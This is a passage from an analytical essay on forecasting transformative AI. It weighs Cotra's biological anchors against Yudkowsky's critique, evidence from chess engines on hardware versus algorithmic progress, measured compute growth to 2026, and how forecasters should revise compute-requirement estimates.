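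An imaginary spokesman for Open Philanthropy points out a related inconsistency in Yudkowsky's argument. Yudkowsky says that Cotra's architecture probably wouldn't work at all, so her figure isn't even a soft upper bound, yet he also says that her figure is predictably too high. Yudkowsky grants that "there's some justice to that" and separates the two claims. He now says that the method reveals very little about when AGI will arrive, and that he thinks Cotra's dates are too late because of his own model of AI. Unknown algorithms alone are therefore no reason to expect AGI early.

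### Using the estimate as a bound

Karnofsky's main reply is that Cotra's anchors bound the answer and were not meant to pinpoint it. Cotra thinks her median is likely to be too high in one respect, because researchers may find a way that needs less compute than the one she describes. She also adjusts somewhat in the other direction for obstacles besides compute.

The bound holds only if something like the methods of 2020 would work with enough compute. Yudkowsky thinks this assumption is probably false. He suspected that a model with GPT-3's architecture, scaled up to the size Cotra treats as human-equivalent, would stop improving at a level not far above GPT-3's. Karnofsky thinks the assumption is probably true, provided that researchers also have decades to improve the methods and the training environments. Both consider the assumption tentative, and no calculation about the brain can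 show whether it is true.

An upper bound on the computing power AI needs can be informative even if nobody will ever be able to use that much. One commenter on Karnofsky's reply imagined that governments capped AI experiments at ten times the computing power of today's largest, and that somebody then proved 100 times would be enough for human-level AI. The cap would rule out an experiment that large, but human-level AI under the cap would look much more likely, because better algorithms often cut the computing power needed by a factor of ten.

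Another commenter objected that this doesn't work for larger gaps. A saving of ten orders of magnitude usually comes from a different class of algorithm, and the computing power the old algorithm needs is a poor guide to what the new one will need. A defender answered that such savings are routine in classical computer science, and that knowing a slow method exists is often good evidence that a problem is solvable. He would spread his probability evenly over the orders of magnitude between the amount of computing power that has already failed and the amount that would be enough. Each would get about 5% if there were 20 of them, or 2.5% if there were 40.

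This is a reasonable starting point when nothing else is known. But Cotra's medium-horizon figure is about 11 orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training compute, so the objection applies to it almost fully.

Compute may also be the wrong thing to bound. One critic, who had built tests for language models, argued that nobody knew whether existing text contained enough information to teach a model general understanding, or how to tell. Karnofsky found this one of the most compelling objections to the anchors, and stronger than the ones Yudkowsky focused on.

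### Why compute might still deserve the most weight

Carl Shulman defended the emphasis on hardware in a comment on Yudkowsky's essay. Progress in AI depends on compute, research labour and time. Compute has grown by many orders of magnitude and labour by only a few, so he thought growth in compute explained more of the progress under plausible ways of estimating each input's contribution. A forecaster should use all three inputs but give compute the most attention, including its role in making software improvements possible.

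Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, replied that labour drives the rate at which algorithms improve. A constant number of researchers still finds new algorithms every year, so slow growth in labour doesn't imply slow growth in knowledge. Forecasters still have to predict when algorithms and compute together will reach human level.

Shulman answered that experiments with old and new software could separate the contributions of hardware and software, and that the results tended to favour hardware. Kosoy was puzzled about how this claim could pass some obvious tests. Kosoy asked whether alpha-beta pruning, the search method of traditional chess programs, could match DeepMind's AlphaGo at Go with any reasonable amount of extra compute, and whether Eliza, a 1960s chatbot, could compete with GPT-3 if scaled up.

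Yudkowsky makes a similar objection with numbers. If the compute requirement halves every two to three years, researchers using only methods from before 2017 should be able to match GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019, with about twice the compute. With methods from 2006, they should be able to play Go at a professional level with 8 to 16 times what AlphaGo used. He evidently finds both incredible. (In the essay, he leaves Open Philanthropy's reply blank because he couldn't predict what it would be.)

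Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, tried to reconcile the two views by suggesting that each algorithm has a range in which more compute makes it better, and that returns fall steeply above that range. A new algorithm may be only moderately better than an old one within the old one's range. Its main advantage is that it keeps improving with amounts of compute that would barely improve the old one. On this view, Eliza's useful range ended long ago, so it is not a counterexample.

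Kosoy thought this could justify using the anchors as upper bounds, at least if researchers find the best algorithm for a given amount of compute soon after that compute becomes available. But she doubted that one smooth relation between compute and performance would hold across very different algorithms. If the methods of 2020 were close to the limit of what they could do, the performance of their successors might depend on compute in a completely different way.

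Even if Shulman is right that hardware drives most progress, he has answered only part of Yudkowsky's argument. Knowing this helps a forecaster judge how fast AI is improving, but not how much compute it needs.

### Chess on old and new computers

Chess programs go back decades, and their strength can be measured on one consistent scale, the Elo rating. In *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, Christiano (2021) offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would measure how much of the programs' progress came from bigger computers, from better software, and from software better adapted to bigger computers.

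He proposed two matches between an old program and a new one. In the first, the old program runs on its original hardware, and the goal is to find how little compute the new one needs to beat it. In the second, the new program runs on modern hardware, and the goal is to find how much compute the old one needs to win. The first mostly measures better software. The second also includes adaptation to bigger computers, so it should show a larger gain.

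Most of the first experiment had already been done. Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, had the chess engine Stockfish 8 play thousands of games against slower versions of itself and against older engines. Stockfish matched Kasparov's rating of about 2850 at only 68 MIPS, roughly the speed of a 1994 home computer. Hippke put its advantage over older programs at two to three orders of magnitude at most, and found that the advantage shrank on even slower machines, which can do little with any program. He estimated that his conversions between machines were off by less than 50%. But he didn't reduce the memory to match the old computers, which may have helped Stockfish.

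Christiano's figure of a 50-fold saving over Fritz, from his comments on Yudkowsky's essay, rests on Hippke's results. A modern computer would have cut the cost of winning the 1995 championship by a factor of well over 1,000. He concluded that software had contributed several times less than hardware at that level. Software looked far more important at the strength programs had reached by 2015, because the old algorithms basically couldn't be scaled up that far.

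Hippke (2021), in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware*, then tried the second match, running Rebel 6, a leading engine of the 1990s, against a recent Stockfish on a modern computer. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which made it impossible to measure how far behind it was, so he switched to two versions of Stockfish, from 2013 and 2021. The older one needed 32 times as much compute to match the newer. Good home processors had become about eight times faster in those years, which closed 30% to 50% of the gap in rating, and Hippke credited algorithms with the rest. He tested only fast games, and the split between hardware and algorithms depends on which rating list he used.

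| Target | Saving from software | Gain from hardware |
|---|---|---|
| The 1995 championship | About 50-fold, with an engine from 2016 | Well over 1,000-fold |
| Stockfish's strength in 2021, starting from its 2013 version | 32-fold | About 8-fold |
| Stockfish's strength around 2021, starting from Rebel 6 | Not measurable | – |

How much compute better software saves depends on the target level of play, because each doubling of compute helps a chess program less than the last. In the discussion of Christiano's proposal, Hippke estimated that a doubling adds about 300 Elo points on a very slow machine, about 70 in the range where engines usually run, and about 30 after ten or so doublings. At a modest target, the old program is still improving quickly, so a moderate amount of extra compute makes up for its worse software. Near the old program's ceiling, each small gain takes another doubling,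 so new software saves an enormous amount of compute.

Charlie Steiner, another commenter on Yudkowsky's essay, expressed this in a toy model. Suppose that strength equals log(log(compute)) plus a steady contribution from software. If compute grows exponentially, log(compute) grows in proportion to time, t, and with the constants left out,

strength = log(t) + t, so the rate of improvement = 1/t + 1.

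The first term comes from hardware and shrinks every year, while the second comes from software and stays the same. The hardware term is therefore larger early on and the software term is larger later, although the pace of each has not changed.

Neural networks also fit Xu's account, because in chess this newer method did worse when compute was scarce. Hippke found that Leela Chess Zero, an engine built on a neural network, needed about twice as much compute as Stockfish 8 to reach a rating of 3000 on old hardware.

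The size of the saving depends as much on which old program is used for comparison as on the target. Stockfish's 68 MIPS is about 44,000 times less than Moravec's 3 million MIPS for matching Deep Blue, whereas the saving over Fritz is 50-fold. The 68 MIPS is also about 1.5 million times less than Moravec's figure for the whole brain. For chess, at least, the brain's computing power was a very poor guide to what a machine needs, as Yudkowsky would expect, though Moravec could still answer that chess uses little of the brain.

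### How far the chess results carry over

One critic of Christiano's proposal thought chess was a misleading choice. A field has a long record of steady progress only if nobody solved it quickly, and chess programs improved through many small tricks. In some other fields, a single paper has cut the compute requirement by 20 orders of magnitude, while in others algorithms have hardly improved since the early days of computing.

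The evidence from other fields is mixed. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT Solving* (2020) compared programs for SAT, the problem of finding values that make a logical formula true, by running modern solvers on 20-year-old computers and 20-year-old solvers on modern ones. It found that algorithms had contributed at least as much as hardware to progress. In machine learning, OpenAI found a 44-fold saving from better algorithms since 2012, compared with 11-fold from cheaper hardware over the same period, according to a report quoted in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement*. OpenAI measured the saving at the performance level of AlexNet, a 2012 image-recognition network. This is equivalent to Christiano's first match, so the figure probably understates what new algorithms save on harder tasks.

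Go looks like the clearest support for Kosoy, but part of the apparent saving from software is compute used earlier in training. A commenter on Christiano's proposal reported that KataGo, a neural-network program, reaches a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no search, while older programs can't reach it even on large clusters. KataGo's training, however, took more compute than 20-year-old hardware could have supplied. Christiano wanted to keep such effects out of the chess experiment for this reason.

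### What "2020-equivalent" compute means

Cotra starts with the computing power AI would need with 2020 algorithms and assumes this requirement falls at a steady rate. She therefore treats a FLOP in 2035 as equivalent to some fixed number of 2020 FLOP, whatever the task.

Chess has no such fixed number. The 50-fold saving at the 1995 level took about 21 years, so the compute requirement halved every 3.7 years. The 32-fold saving near the top level took eight years, so the requirement halved every 1.6 years. Over 20 years, the first rate would cut the requirement about 40-fold and the second almost 6,000-fold. Some of the difference may come from changes in the pace of research, since the two savings cover different years. Even so, a rate measured at an easy target could be badly wrong for a hard one, and transformative AI was far beyond anything 2020 algorithms had done.

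There may also be no exchange rate. If a method stops improving before it reaches the target, no amount of compute used with it is equivalent to a smaller amount used with a better method. In the comments on Yudkowsky's essay, Kosoy asked what "2020-equivalent" would mean in that case. Daniel Kokotajlo answered that about 10^35 FLOP would probably be enough with 2020 methods, and Kosoy replied that she had asked what the term meant, not how much compute it would take. The term does have a meaning if Kokotajlo is right, and Cotra's 10% for "none of these" leaves some room for him to be wrong. Xu expected the exchange rate to change smoothly from year to year. Elo ratings make it possible to check this in chess, but nobody has a comparable scale for ability in the real world.

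### Which uses survive

Unknown algorithms weaken upper bounds less than other estimates, but how much depends on what is being bounded. The brain is good evidence that some design can think at human level with the brain's amount of computation, and Yudkowsky relies on this himself. Cotra's bound on training is weaker because it requires the methods of 2020, or something close to them, to keep improving over many orders of magnitude of computation. Someone who doubts that they will should treat her figures as conditional on that assumption.

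An estimate can still give a rough range if the range is very wide. Yudkowsky's heckler suggests that Moravec's estimate at least implies that AGI is unlikely while the best supercomputers perform only 10^7 operations per second, and likely by the time they perform 10^19. The low end is reasonable for the methods of the time. The high end also assumes that researchers will learn how to use the machines, and Yudkowsky notes that supercomputers with plenty of computing power still couldn't match a spider's vision and agility.

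A central value such as Cotra's median can't be treated as a best guess of the computing power that AI in general needs. New knowledge can only lower the requirement, which would make her median too high, but the methods she assumes might also fail at any scale, which would make it too low. Nobody has shown that these errors are equally likely or similar in size. Her median can still be a fair estimate for one family of methods, assuming they work.

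Unknown algorithms make forecast dates the least reliable use of the estimates, because a date requires both the central value and a rate of algorithmic progress that depends on the target. Karnofsky's more modest use, judging which dates would be surprising, is reliable to the extent that the upper bound is. Yudkowsky wouldn't trust even that, and advises planning for two years of warning or less.

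## Testing the 2020 forecast against data from 2020 to 2026

Nobody can test Cotra's compute requirement yet, but she also forecast how fast companies would approach it, and that depends on four things people can measure: how much companies spend on their largest training run, how much computation a dollar buys, how long a run lasts, and how quickly better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a fixed result. Multiplying the growth factors for the first three gives the growth in physical training compute. Multiplying that by the fourth gives the growth in effective compute, which is physical compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms since some base year.

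### Forecast and measured growth

Tom Davidson published a successor to Cotra's model in 2023. It adds a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research by doing some of the work. According to *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he expected about three years between AI that could do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. In 2025 John Crox supplied Davidson's model with measured growth rates from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI. Alexander based his 2026 retrospective, *What Happened With Bio Anchors*, on Crox's comparison.

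Cotra stated her rates as doubling times. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* lists them as 2 or 2.5 years for spending, 2.5 years for computation per dollar and 2 to 3.5 years for algorithms. A doubling time of T years means growth by a factor of 2^(1/T) a year.

| Growth per year | Cotra, from 2025 | Davidson's original settings | Measured by Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
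| Spending on the largest run | 1.3–1.4× | 1.9× | About 2.6× |
| Computation per dollar | 1.3× | Very little growth | 1.35–1.6× |
| Length of training runs | Left out | Left out | Up to about 1.3× |
| Physical compute | 1.7–1.9× | About 1.9× | 4–5× |
| Algorithmic progress | 1.2–1.4× | About 1.3× | About 3× |
| Effective compute | 2.1–2.6× | About 2.5× | About 12× |

Alexander gives different totals. He writes that Cotra and Davidson expected AI to get 3.6 times better every year, and that it actually got 10.7 times better, which is close to Crox's figure of 12. Alexander and Crox both use 3× a year for algorithms, but Alexander multiplies it by 3.6× for physical compute and Crox by 4 to 5×. Epoch's growth rates for spending and hardware multiply to about 3.5× a year, while the training FLOP it counted directly grew about 4.6× a year. Longer training runs probably explain some of the difference.

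The 3.6× figure for the forecasts looks like a mistake. Alexander gives the same number for the measured growth in physical compute, and neither model's inputs multiply to 3.6×. Cotra's date of 2050 also implies a lower figure. Alexander describes her model as crossing twelve orders of magnitude, which over the 30 years from 2020 requires growth of 10^(12/30), or 2.5× a year.

The table compares Cotra's growth rates for 2025 onwards with measured rates for earlier years, which is unfair to her. For 2025, she expected the most expensive training run to cost $1 billion and a dollar to buy 4×10^17 FLOP, giving a total of 4×10^26 FLOP. AlphaStar had used 1.3×10^23 FLOP in 2019, so her forecast implied that physical compute would grow by about 3.8× a year. If training compute grew by 4 to 4.6× a year from GPT-3's level in 2020, it reached 3 to 6×10^26 FLOP in 2025, a range that includes her forecast.

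Some of the forecast's accuracy was luck, because two errors partly offset each other. Cotra probably set spending too high, since Epoch estimated that GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in early 2025, cost about $400 million to train. She also set the computation per dollar too low. In 2022 she raised that figure almost tenfold, because newer chips were two to three times as powerful, big companies paid a third to a half of the public rental price, and developers were getting about half of a chip's peak speed instead of a third.

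Alexander says she was "pretty close" on spending and hardware prices. That is a fair description of her figures for 2025, but not of her long-run growth rate for spending. Over five years, growth of 1.4× a year multiplies spending by less than 6, while growth of 2.6× a year multiplies it by almost 120.

Other forecasters did worse than Cotra. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament that included 80 "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier contests, and about 30 of them answered the questions that match Cotra's inputs. Hadshar reports that their median for the most expensive training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, which companies had passed by 2023. They expected spending to double every 8.4 years, computation per dollar every 4.1 years and algorithmic efficiency every 1.6 years, for combined growth of about 2× a year. In Cotra's model these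 inputs delay the median date for transformative AI to about 2090.

### Where the slow rate came from

Cotra's main source for algorithmic progress was the OpenAI study that found a 44-fold saving. Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown rebuilt six image classifiers from 2012 to 2019, trained each until it matched AlexNet, and counted the FLOP it needed. The FLOP needed halved about every 16 months, or fell 1.7-fold a year. Cotra also had a halving time of 13 months for a kind of optimisation software, and a range of 13 to 36 months from Christiano's reading of a 2013 survey of six fields.

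She then chose slower rates because researchers can't work directly on a transformative model that doesn't exist yet, as they can on a well-defined benchmark. Her other reason was that such a model might need separate advances in vision, language and the control of movement.

Alexander thinks she missed an effect that works in the opposite direction. Matching AlexNet was easy by 2019, and later research found that the apparent speed of progress can differ tenfold between easy and hard tasks. Chess programs show the same pattern.

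Her adjustment from 1.7× to 1.3× a year explains only about 30% of the gap between 1.3× and 3× on a logarithmic scale. The rest of the error was already in the study. Hobbhahn's 2022 version of the model, which Alexander praises for expecting faster progress, used 1.5 to 1.7× a year. That was closer than Cotra's rate but still far too slow if 3× is right.

When Cotra released the draft, she warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that her numbers were "very much in flux". The report itself says that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main input. The blogger nostalgebraist noted this in 2022, but only in an aside to a criticism about Moore's law. However, as Hadshar notes, the forecasts Cotra called "most likely to be knowably mistaken" were the ones for hardware prices.

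### What the error does to the date

If effective compute grows at a constant rate, the time needed to reach a requirement is

years = orders of magnitude to cross ÷ log10(growth per year).

| Growth per year | Years to cross 12 orders of magnitude | Extra years for one more |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5× (the models' inputs) | 30.2 | 2.5 |
| 3.6× (Alexander's figure for the forecasts) | 21.6 | 1.8 |
| 10.7× (Alexander's measured figure) | 11.7 | 1.0 |
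| 12× (Crox's measured figure) | 11.1 | 0.9 |

With a 2020 start, the forecast date is 2050 in the first row and 2031 or 2032 in the last two. Getting the growth rate wrong shifts the date by nearly 20 years, while getting the requirement wrong by a factor of ten shifts it by one to two and a half years. Alexander concludes that the choice between Cotra's anchors hardly matters compared with algorithmic progress.

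But a factor of ten is a small error in an estimate of the requirement. Cotra's medians for the short and long horizons are seven orders of magnitude apart. Growth of 2.5× a year would take almost 18 years to cover that gap, and growth of 10.7× a year would still take about 7. Faster growth means that an error in the requirement shifts the forecast date less, but it doesn't make estimates of the requirement more accurate.

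Constant growth is also a simplification, because Cotra limited how far algorithms could improve. Under her medium-horizon anchor, better algorithms halve the required computation every two years but can reduce it by a factor of 1,000 at most, from 3×10^34 to 3×10^31 FLOP. At her rate, algorithmic progress would reach that limit and stop in about 2040, but at 3× a year it would do so in 2026.

This weakens Alexander's claim that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the forecast very close. If the rest of Cotra's model stays the same, companies have 4×10^26 FLOP in 2025, and that amount grows by a factor of about 1.9 each year. They then reach 3×10^31 FLOP in roughly 2043, whether algorithms hit the limit in 2026 or in 2040. For the anchor Cotra considered most likely, changing the rate of algorithmic progress but not its limit would hardly move the date.

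### How the corrected model reaches 2030

Alexander reports that Davidson's model predicts AGI in 2030 once Crox enters Epoch's numbers. Crox also lowered the compute requirement for AI that can do all economically valuable tasks from 10^36 effective FLOP to 2×10^32, measured with 2022 algorithms.

| Change to Davidson's model | Date of full automation |
|---|---|
| None | About 2040 |
| Measured growth rates | Late 2034 |
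| Lower requirement | 2032 |
| Both | Late 2028 |
| Both, across three scenarios with different assumptions | 2026 to 2035, with a mean of 2030 |

The lower requirement moves the date by eight years, and the measured growth rates move it by five or six. Crox based the lower requirement on a judgment that the AI systems of late 2024 could automate about 2.5% of the tasks in AI research. Davidson's model then puts the requirement for full automation a little over five orders of magnitude above the level of those systems. Crox considered anything from 1% to 10% reasonable and admitted that the figure was hard to ground in data.

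The growth rates are a real correction, because Epoch measured them without trying to make the model produce a date of 2030. With those alone, the model gives 2034. The rest of the change comes from a judgement about how close the AI of 2024 was to doing researchers' work. Most people rely on the same kind of judgement when they guess a date without a model, so agreement between the corrected model and current opinion is weak confirmation.

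The same problem goes back to 2020. Kokotajlo recalls changing each input in Cotra's spreadsheet to what he thought was right and getting a median forecast of about 2030. Yudkowsky asked him why he didn't admit that the intuition came first, if the same method can produce 2030 or 2050. Kokotajlo answered that working with the model had changed his intuitions, though he found it hard to be sure which caused which.

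One commenter on Alexander's retrospective suspected that Cotra's employer and the opinions around her had influenced her date, and that she would have adjusted another input if she had estimated faster algorithmic progress. The commenter pointed to her 2022 update, which moved her median to 2040 through about five changes, none of them simply a faster rate for algorithms. Alexander replied that she had only one relevant study to work from, and that the forecast would still have been much too late if she had adjusted the study's result upwards. He is right about the study's own figure, since growth of 1.7× a year for algorithms and 1.9× for physical compute would take until about 2044 to cross twelve orders of magnitude. But the commenter was asking about all of her inputs, and she had plenty of freedom to adjust the others.

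Predicting events that haven't happened yet is a better test of the corrected model. In Crox's central scenario, AI can automate at least 10% of AI research tasks by the end of 2025, 20% by the end of 2026 and half by the end of 2027. In his aggressive scenario, it can automate every task by the end of 2026. These dates are close enough to be useful if people can agree on how to measure the share of research tasks AI can automate.

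### How uncertain the faster rate is

Researchers can roughly count physical compute from chips and training time, but they have to infer algorithmic progress by comparing how well different models perform for their training compute. Their estimate depends on which models they compare.

Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* uses a 2022 estimate of algorithmic progress in computer vision by Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. They found progress of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, or 2.5×, with an 80% interval from about 1.8× to 6×. If physical compute grows by 3.6× a year, total growth reaches twelve orders of magnitude in 2035 at the low end of that interval and in 2029 at the high end. Epoch, like Cotra, relies on judgement to extrapolate from vision to transformative AI. It uses an internal poll and enters the result as a distribution, which she did not do.

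Estimates for language models vary more. Some studies group models by capability and track how fast the computing power needed to train a model to each level falls. They have found drops of 16- to 26-fold a year at some levels, but these rates describe developers catching up to models that already exist. A developer can train a small model on a larger one's answers (distillation), and the small model then looks very efficient because the computing power used to train the larger one isn't counted. A company building the most capable model can't do this because it has no better model to copy. Studies that look only at the first stage of training, where a model learns to predict text, leave out distillation and later training, so they probably miss some real gains.

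The catch-up rates can't simply replace Epoch's 3× in Alexander's arithmetic. If algorithms improved 20-fold a year and physical compute grew 3.6-fold, their combined gain would have reached twelve orders of magnitude by the middle of 2026. Either progress at the frontier is slower than that, or the requirement is higher than Alexander assumes.

Adding up individual inventions gives a much lower figure. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues of five common improvements to language models, including better ways to encode the position of words and to split text into pieces. Together the five cut the computing power needed by less than a factor of 1.5. The essay adds rough guesses of another factor of 2 for tricks the study left out and about 3 for designs that run only part of the network at a time. A gain of 3× a year, by contrast, compounds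 to about 700-fold over the six years from mid-2017, when Google researchers introduced the transformer (the design behind current language models), to mid-2023.

Some inventions don't work as multipliers. According to the same essay, an early transformer could in principle read a text of any length, but beyond a fairly short limit it needed so much memory that the chips did almost no useful arithmetic. Later methods removed that limit. They saved little on short texts but made it routine to process long ones, which had been impractical, so no single rate describes their effect on both.

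Schneider-Joseph pointed out to Crox that transformers beat older kinds of network at the size of current models but do worse at small sizes, so a study of small models would underestimate how much computing power transformers save at the frontier. A study will also overestimate lasting progress if it counts gains from settings that developers have tuned for one family of models, since those settings may not help the next. Nobody knows which effect is larger, so 3× a year could be too high or too low.

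### Compute spent on answering

In 2024, developers began to get better results by letting models do much more computation before they answer. This computation is often called test-time compute. Effective compute, as Cotra and Davidson use the term, covers only training.

Suppose two models take the same amount of compute to train, but the second does 100 times as much computation on each answer. If its answers are as good as those of a model with ten times the training compute, a study that compares performance with training compute will report a tenfold gain from algorithms. Part of that gain comes from the extra computation, which is needed each time the model is used.

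*Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* treats test-time compute as the kind of change Yudkowsky warned about. Its author estimates that GPT-5 took at most about ten times as much training compute as GPT-4, whereas each earlier generation took about 100 times as much as the one before. Progress continued anyway, which the author credits largely to test-time compute. Alexander agrees that progress sped up around 2024 but thinks the change was too small to count as a new paradigm, or to explain much of an error measured in orders of magnitude.

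One commenter gave a reason to expect a limited effect. Test-time compute may have provided about two years of progress almost for free, but a model that thinks for longer and longer eventually costs more than a person doing the same job. If so, test-time compute gives a one-time gain on top of the trend in training compute. A forecaster who measures algorithmic progress across 2024 and extends it to 2035 would then be assuming that this gain repeats every year.

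### Who was right

Alexander thinks Cotra's framework was sound and that one bad input made its forecast date wrong. AI did improve mainly through larger training runs, and the scaling laws have mostly held. The critic thinks the outcome vindicates Yudkowsky, who rejected both the method and the date.

Both treat 2050 as wrong, but transformative AI hasn't arrived, so they are comparing her forecast with other forecasts. Cotra's model gave about an 8% chance that enough compute would be available by 2030. For 2036, *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* lists 18% as her best guess, with 2% in her conservative version and 45% in her aggressive one. If transformative AI arrives in 2030, forecasters who gave that year a higher probability will deserve more credit than she does, but that wouldn't prove her forecast wrong, since events with an 8% chance do happen. An early arrival would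 also be consistent with Karnofsky's use of her anchors as upper bounds.

Yudkowsky's prediction is harder to score because his essay didn't assign probabilities to years. Alexander summarises it as the view that either deep learning would succeed quickly or people would find something better before the 2050s. This was a good reason to expect an earlier date than Cotra's, and opinion has moved in his direction. But Yudkowsky also suspected that a much larger GPT-3 would soon stop improving, and later models went far beyond GPT-3's level. This is more evidence against his view of scaling than for it, though it is imperfect evidence because those models differ from GPT-3 in more than size.

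Alexander can fairly claim that Cotra forecast physical compute well up to 2025, and that treating progress as growth in compute has been more useful than her critics expected. He also says that her anchors fit how far AI seems to have come and how far it seems to have left to go. But this second claim relies on an impression of the distance remaining, and her anchors were supposed to replace such impressions.

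At Alexander's measured rate of algorithmic progress, the largest training runs of 2026 are equivalent to about 5×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. That is above the median of Cotra's lifetime anchor, 10^28 FLOP, and below the medians of the other five anchors. If the measured rate is right, the lifetime anchor has lost some credibility, while the other five are consistent with transformative AI not having arrived yet. At the same rate, training runs would pass the short-horizon anchor's 10^31 FLOP in 2027.

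## How an estimate should be revised

Each larger model a company trains is a rough test of how much compute an ability needs. If the model has the ability, that much compute was enough, and any higher estimate for the same methods was wrong. If it doesn't, low estimates become less likely to be right. A forecaster can calculate how much less likely only after making two judgements about what the failure means.

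### When compute passes a threshold and nothing happens

Suppose that in 2020 a forecaster thought the requirement was between 10^24 and 10^36 FLOP and spread her probability evenly over those twelve orders of magnitude. Each factor of ten got about 8%, and her median was 10^30. By September 2025, the largest training run for which Epoch AI had published an estimate had used about 5×10^26 FLOP, or 10^26.7. If she concludes from its failure that this much computing power is not enough, she has to take the 22% she had placed below that figure and spread it evenly over the remaining 9.3 orders of magnitude. Her new median is halfway between 10^26.7 and 10^36 on a log scale, at 10^31.35, or about 2×10^31 FLOP. The chance that the next factor of ten will be enough rises to 1/9.3, or 11%.

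Ruling out the low requirements raises her median estimate about twentyfold. But she also thinks success at the next step is more likely, because the companies are now closer to all the remaining requirements.

If her range assumes the algorithms of 2020, she should also account for improvements in algorithms since then. If algorithms become 3× more efficient each year, five years of progress multiply effective compute by 243, so the run of 5×10^26 FLOP is equivalent to about 1.2×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms.

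A forecaster may doubt that a run with enough compute would have worked, because the algorithm or the data could have been wrong. If she gives such a run only a 50% chance of working, she should halve the probability she gave to the requirements that companies have already passed, instead of reducing it to zero.

| Compute tried | Chance that enough compute would have worked | New median | Chance for the next factor of ten |
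|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10^30 | 8% |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 100% | 2×10^31 | 11% |
| 5×10^26 FLOP | 50% | 5×10^30 | 9% |
| 1.2×10^29 FLOP, adjusted for algorithms | 100% | 3×10^32 | 14% |
| 1.2×10^29 FLOP, adjusted for algorithms | 50% | 2×10^31 | 11% |

In the extreme case, failing to reach human level with the estimated computing power is no evidence against the estimate. Byrnes expects that language models will never reach human level and that a different kind of system will do so with about 2×10^22 FLOP. Companies passed that amount years ago, but in his view none of them trained the right kind of system.

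The other judgement is whether the ability has really failed to appear. In AXRP's *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2021), a podcast interview, Cotra defined transformative AI as software that makes economic growth ten times faster, so that the economy doubles every two and a half years instead of every 25. That hasn't happened, but a system with the necessary ability could exist for some time before anyone built the factories and changed the rules that such growth would need. Slow growth is therefore weaker evidence against a low computing requirement than it seems. Defining the ability by a lower bar, such as automating most AI research, avoids this delay but leaves more room to argue about whether a system has met it.

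Cotra's anchors use 2020 algorithms, so the adjusted figure is the right one to compare with them. It has passed only the lifetime anchor's median, so at least half of that anchor's distribution has been ruled out, if the runs were fair tests. Suppose the short-horizon anchor has lost a fifth of its distribution and the remaining anchors have lost nothing. Six years of much larger training runs would then have hardly changed her forecast. The lifetime anchor's weight would fall from 5% to under 3% and the short-horizon anchor's from 20% to 17%, while the medium-horizon anchor's would rise from 30% to 32%.

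If the requirement halves every two to three and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the 2025 run is equivalent to only 1 to 3×10^27 FLOP, which is below even the lifetime anchor's median. A forecaster who decides that algorithms improved faster than Cotra thought therefore has to expect faster future progress, but also has to treat past failures as ruling out more of the low requirements. In the example with evenly spread belief, this second change cancels half of the extra progress made so far.

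### Cotra's revision of 2022

*Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* (Cotra, 2022) gave transformative AI a 15% chance by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, with a median of 2040. According to *Biological Anchors*, the 2020 report had given it a 10% chance by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100.

She listed her reasons for the earlier dates roughly in order of importance:

| Reason | Kind of change |
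|---|---|
| Automating AI research would be enough to count as transformative | Definition |
| Such a system may not need to learn new skills efficiently, so short horizons are more plausible | Argument, based on the new definition |
| Simply scaling up language models deserves its own anchor | Model |
| Useful AI attracts investment and speeds up research | Model |
| Deep learning kept improving with scale | New evidence |
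| Some benchmarks improved faster than forecasters had predicted | New evidence |
| A dollar bought nearly ten times more computation in 2020 than she had assumed | Corrected input |

The first four reasons aren't observations about AI. Cotra originally imagined a system that could do almost everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought that AI able to automate most machine learning research would soon produce such a system. If human researchers needed ten years to get from that AI to the full system, AI that made them ten times faster would cut the time to one year.

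This lower bar also led her to expect a shorter horizon. She had expected a long one because a system would have to learn how to learn, but she now doubted that the first AIs to work as researchers would need that skill. *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines* explains that she had seen little evidence in those two years that training such a skill took less computing power than she had thought. Her new anchor for language models has a horizon of about one second, compared with 32 seconds for the old short-horizon anchor, which cuts the computing power needed to train a system of the same size by a factor of about 32.

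The new evidence was weaker. She had already given an 80% chance that 2020 methods would work if scaled up far enough, so two more years without progress stalling could raise that only a little. She was unsure how much weight to give the benchmarks.

Cotra calculated that what she had seen and thought since 2020 was about three times more likely if transformative AI arrives by 2036 than if it doesn't. She got this by comparing the odds before and after:

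(0.35 ÷ 0.65) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 3.

This doesn't measure the strength of her evidence, because the two probabilities are about different events. An easier milestone is more likely to arrive by 2036 even if nobody has learned anything about AI. The factor of three combines the effects of the evidence, the arguments and the easier milestone, and readers can't tell how much each contributed.

She also had reasons to revise her estimate in the other direction. Companies had found fewer commercial uses for language models than she expected, and the DeepMind result on data meant that a model of the size she assumed would need more training examples than she had thought.

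A commenter found this last change bizarre, because researchers had discovered how to train models with less computing power, yet the forecast for AI moved later. It moved later because Cotra takes the size of the model from the brain and then asks how much data a model of that size needs. Someone who starts from a target level of performance would use the same discovery to lower the estimate of computing power required. Two forecasters can therefore agree on a finding and revise their estimates in opposite directions because they hold different things fixed.

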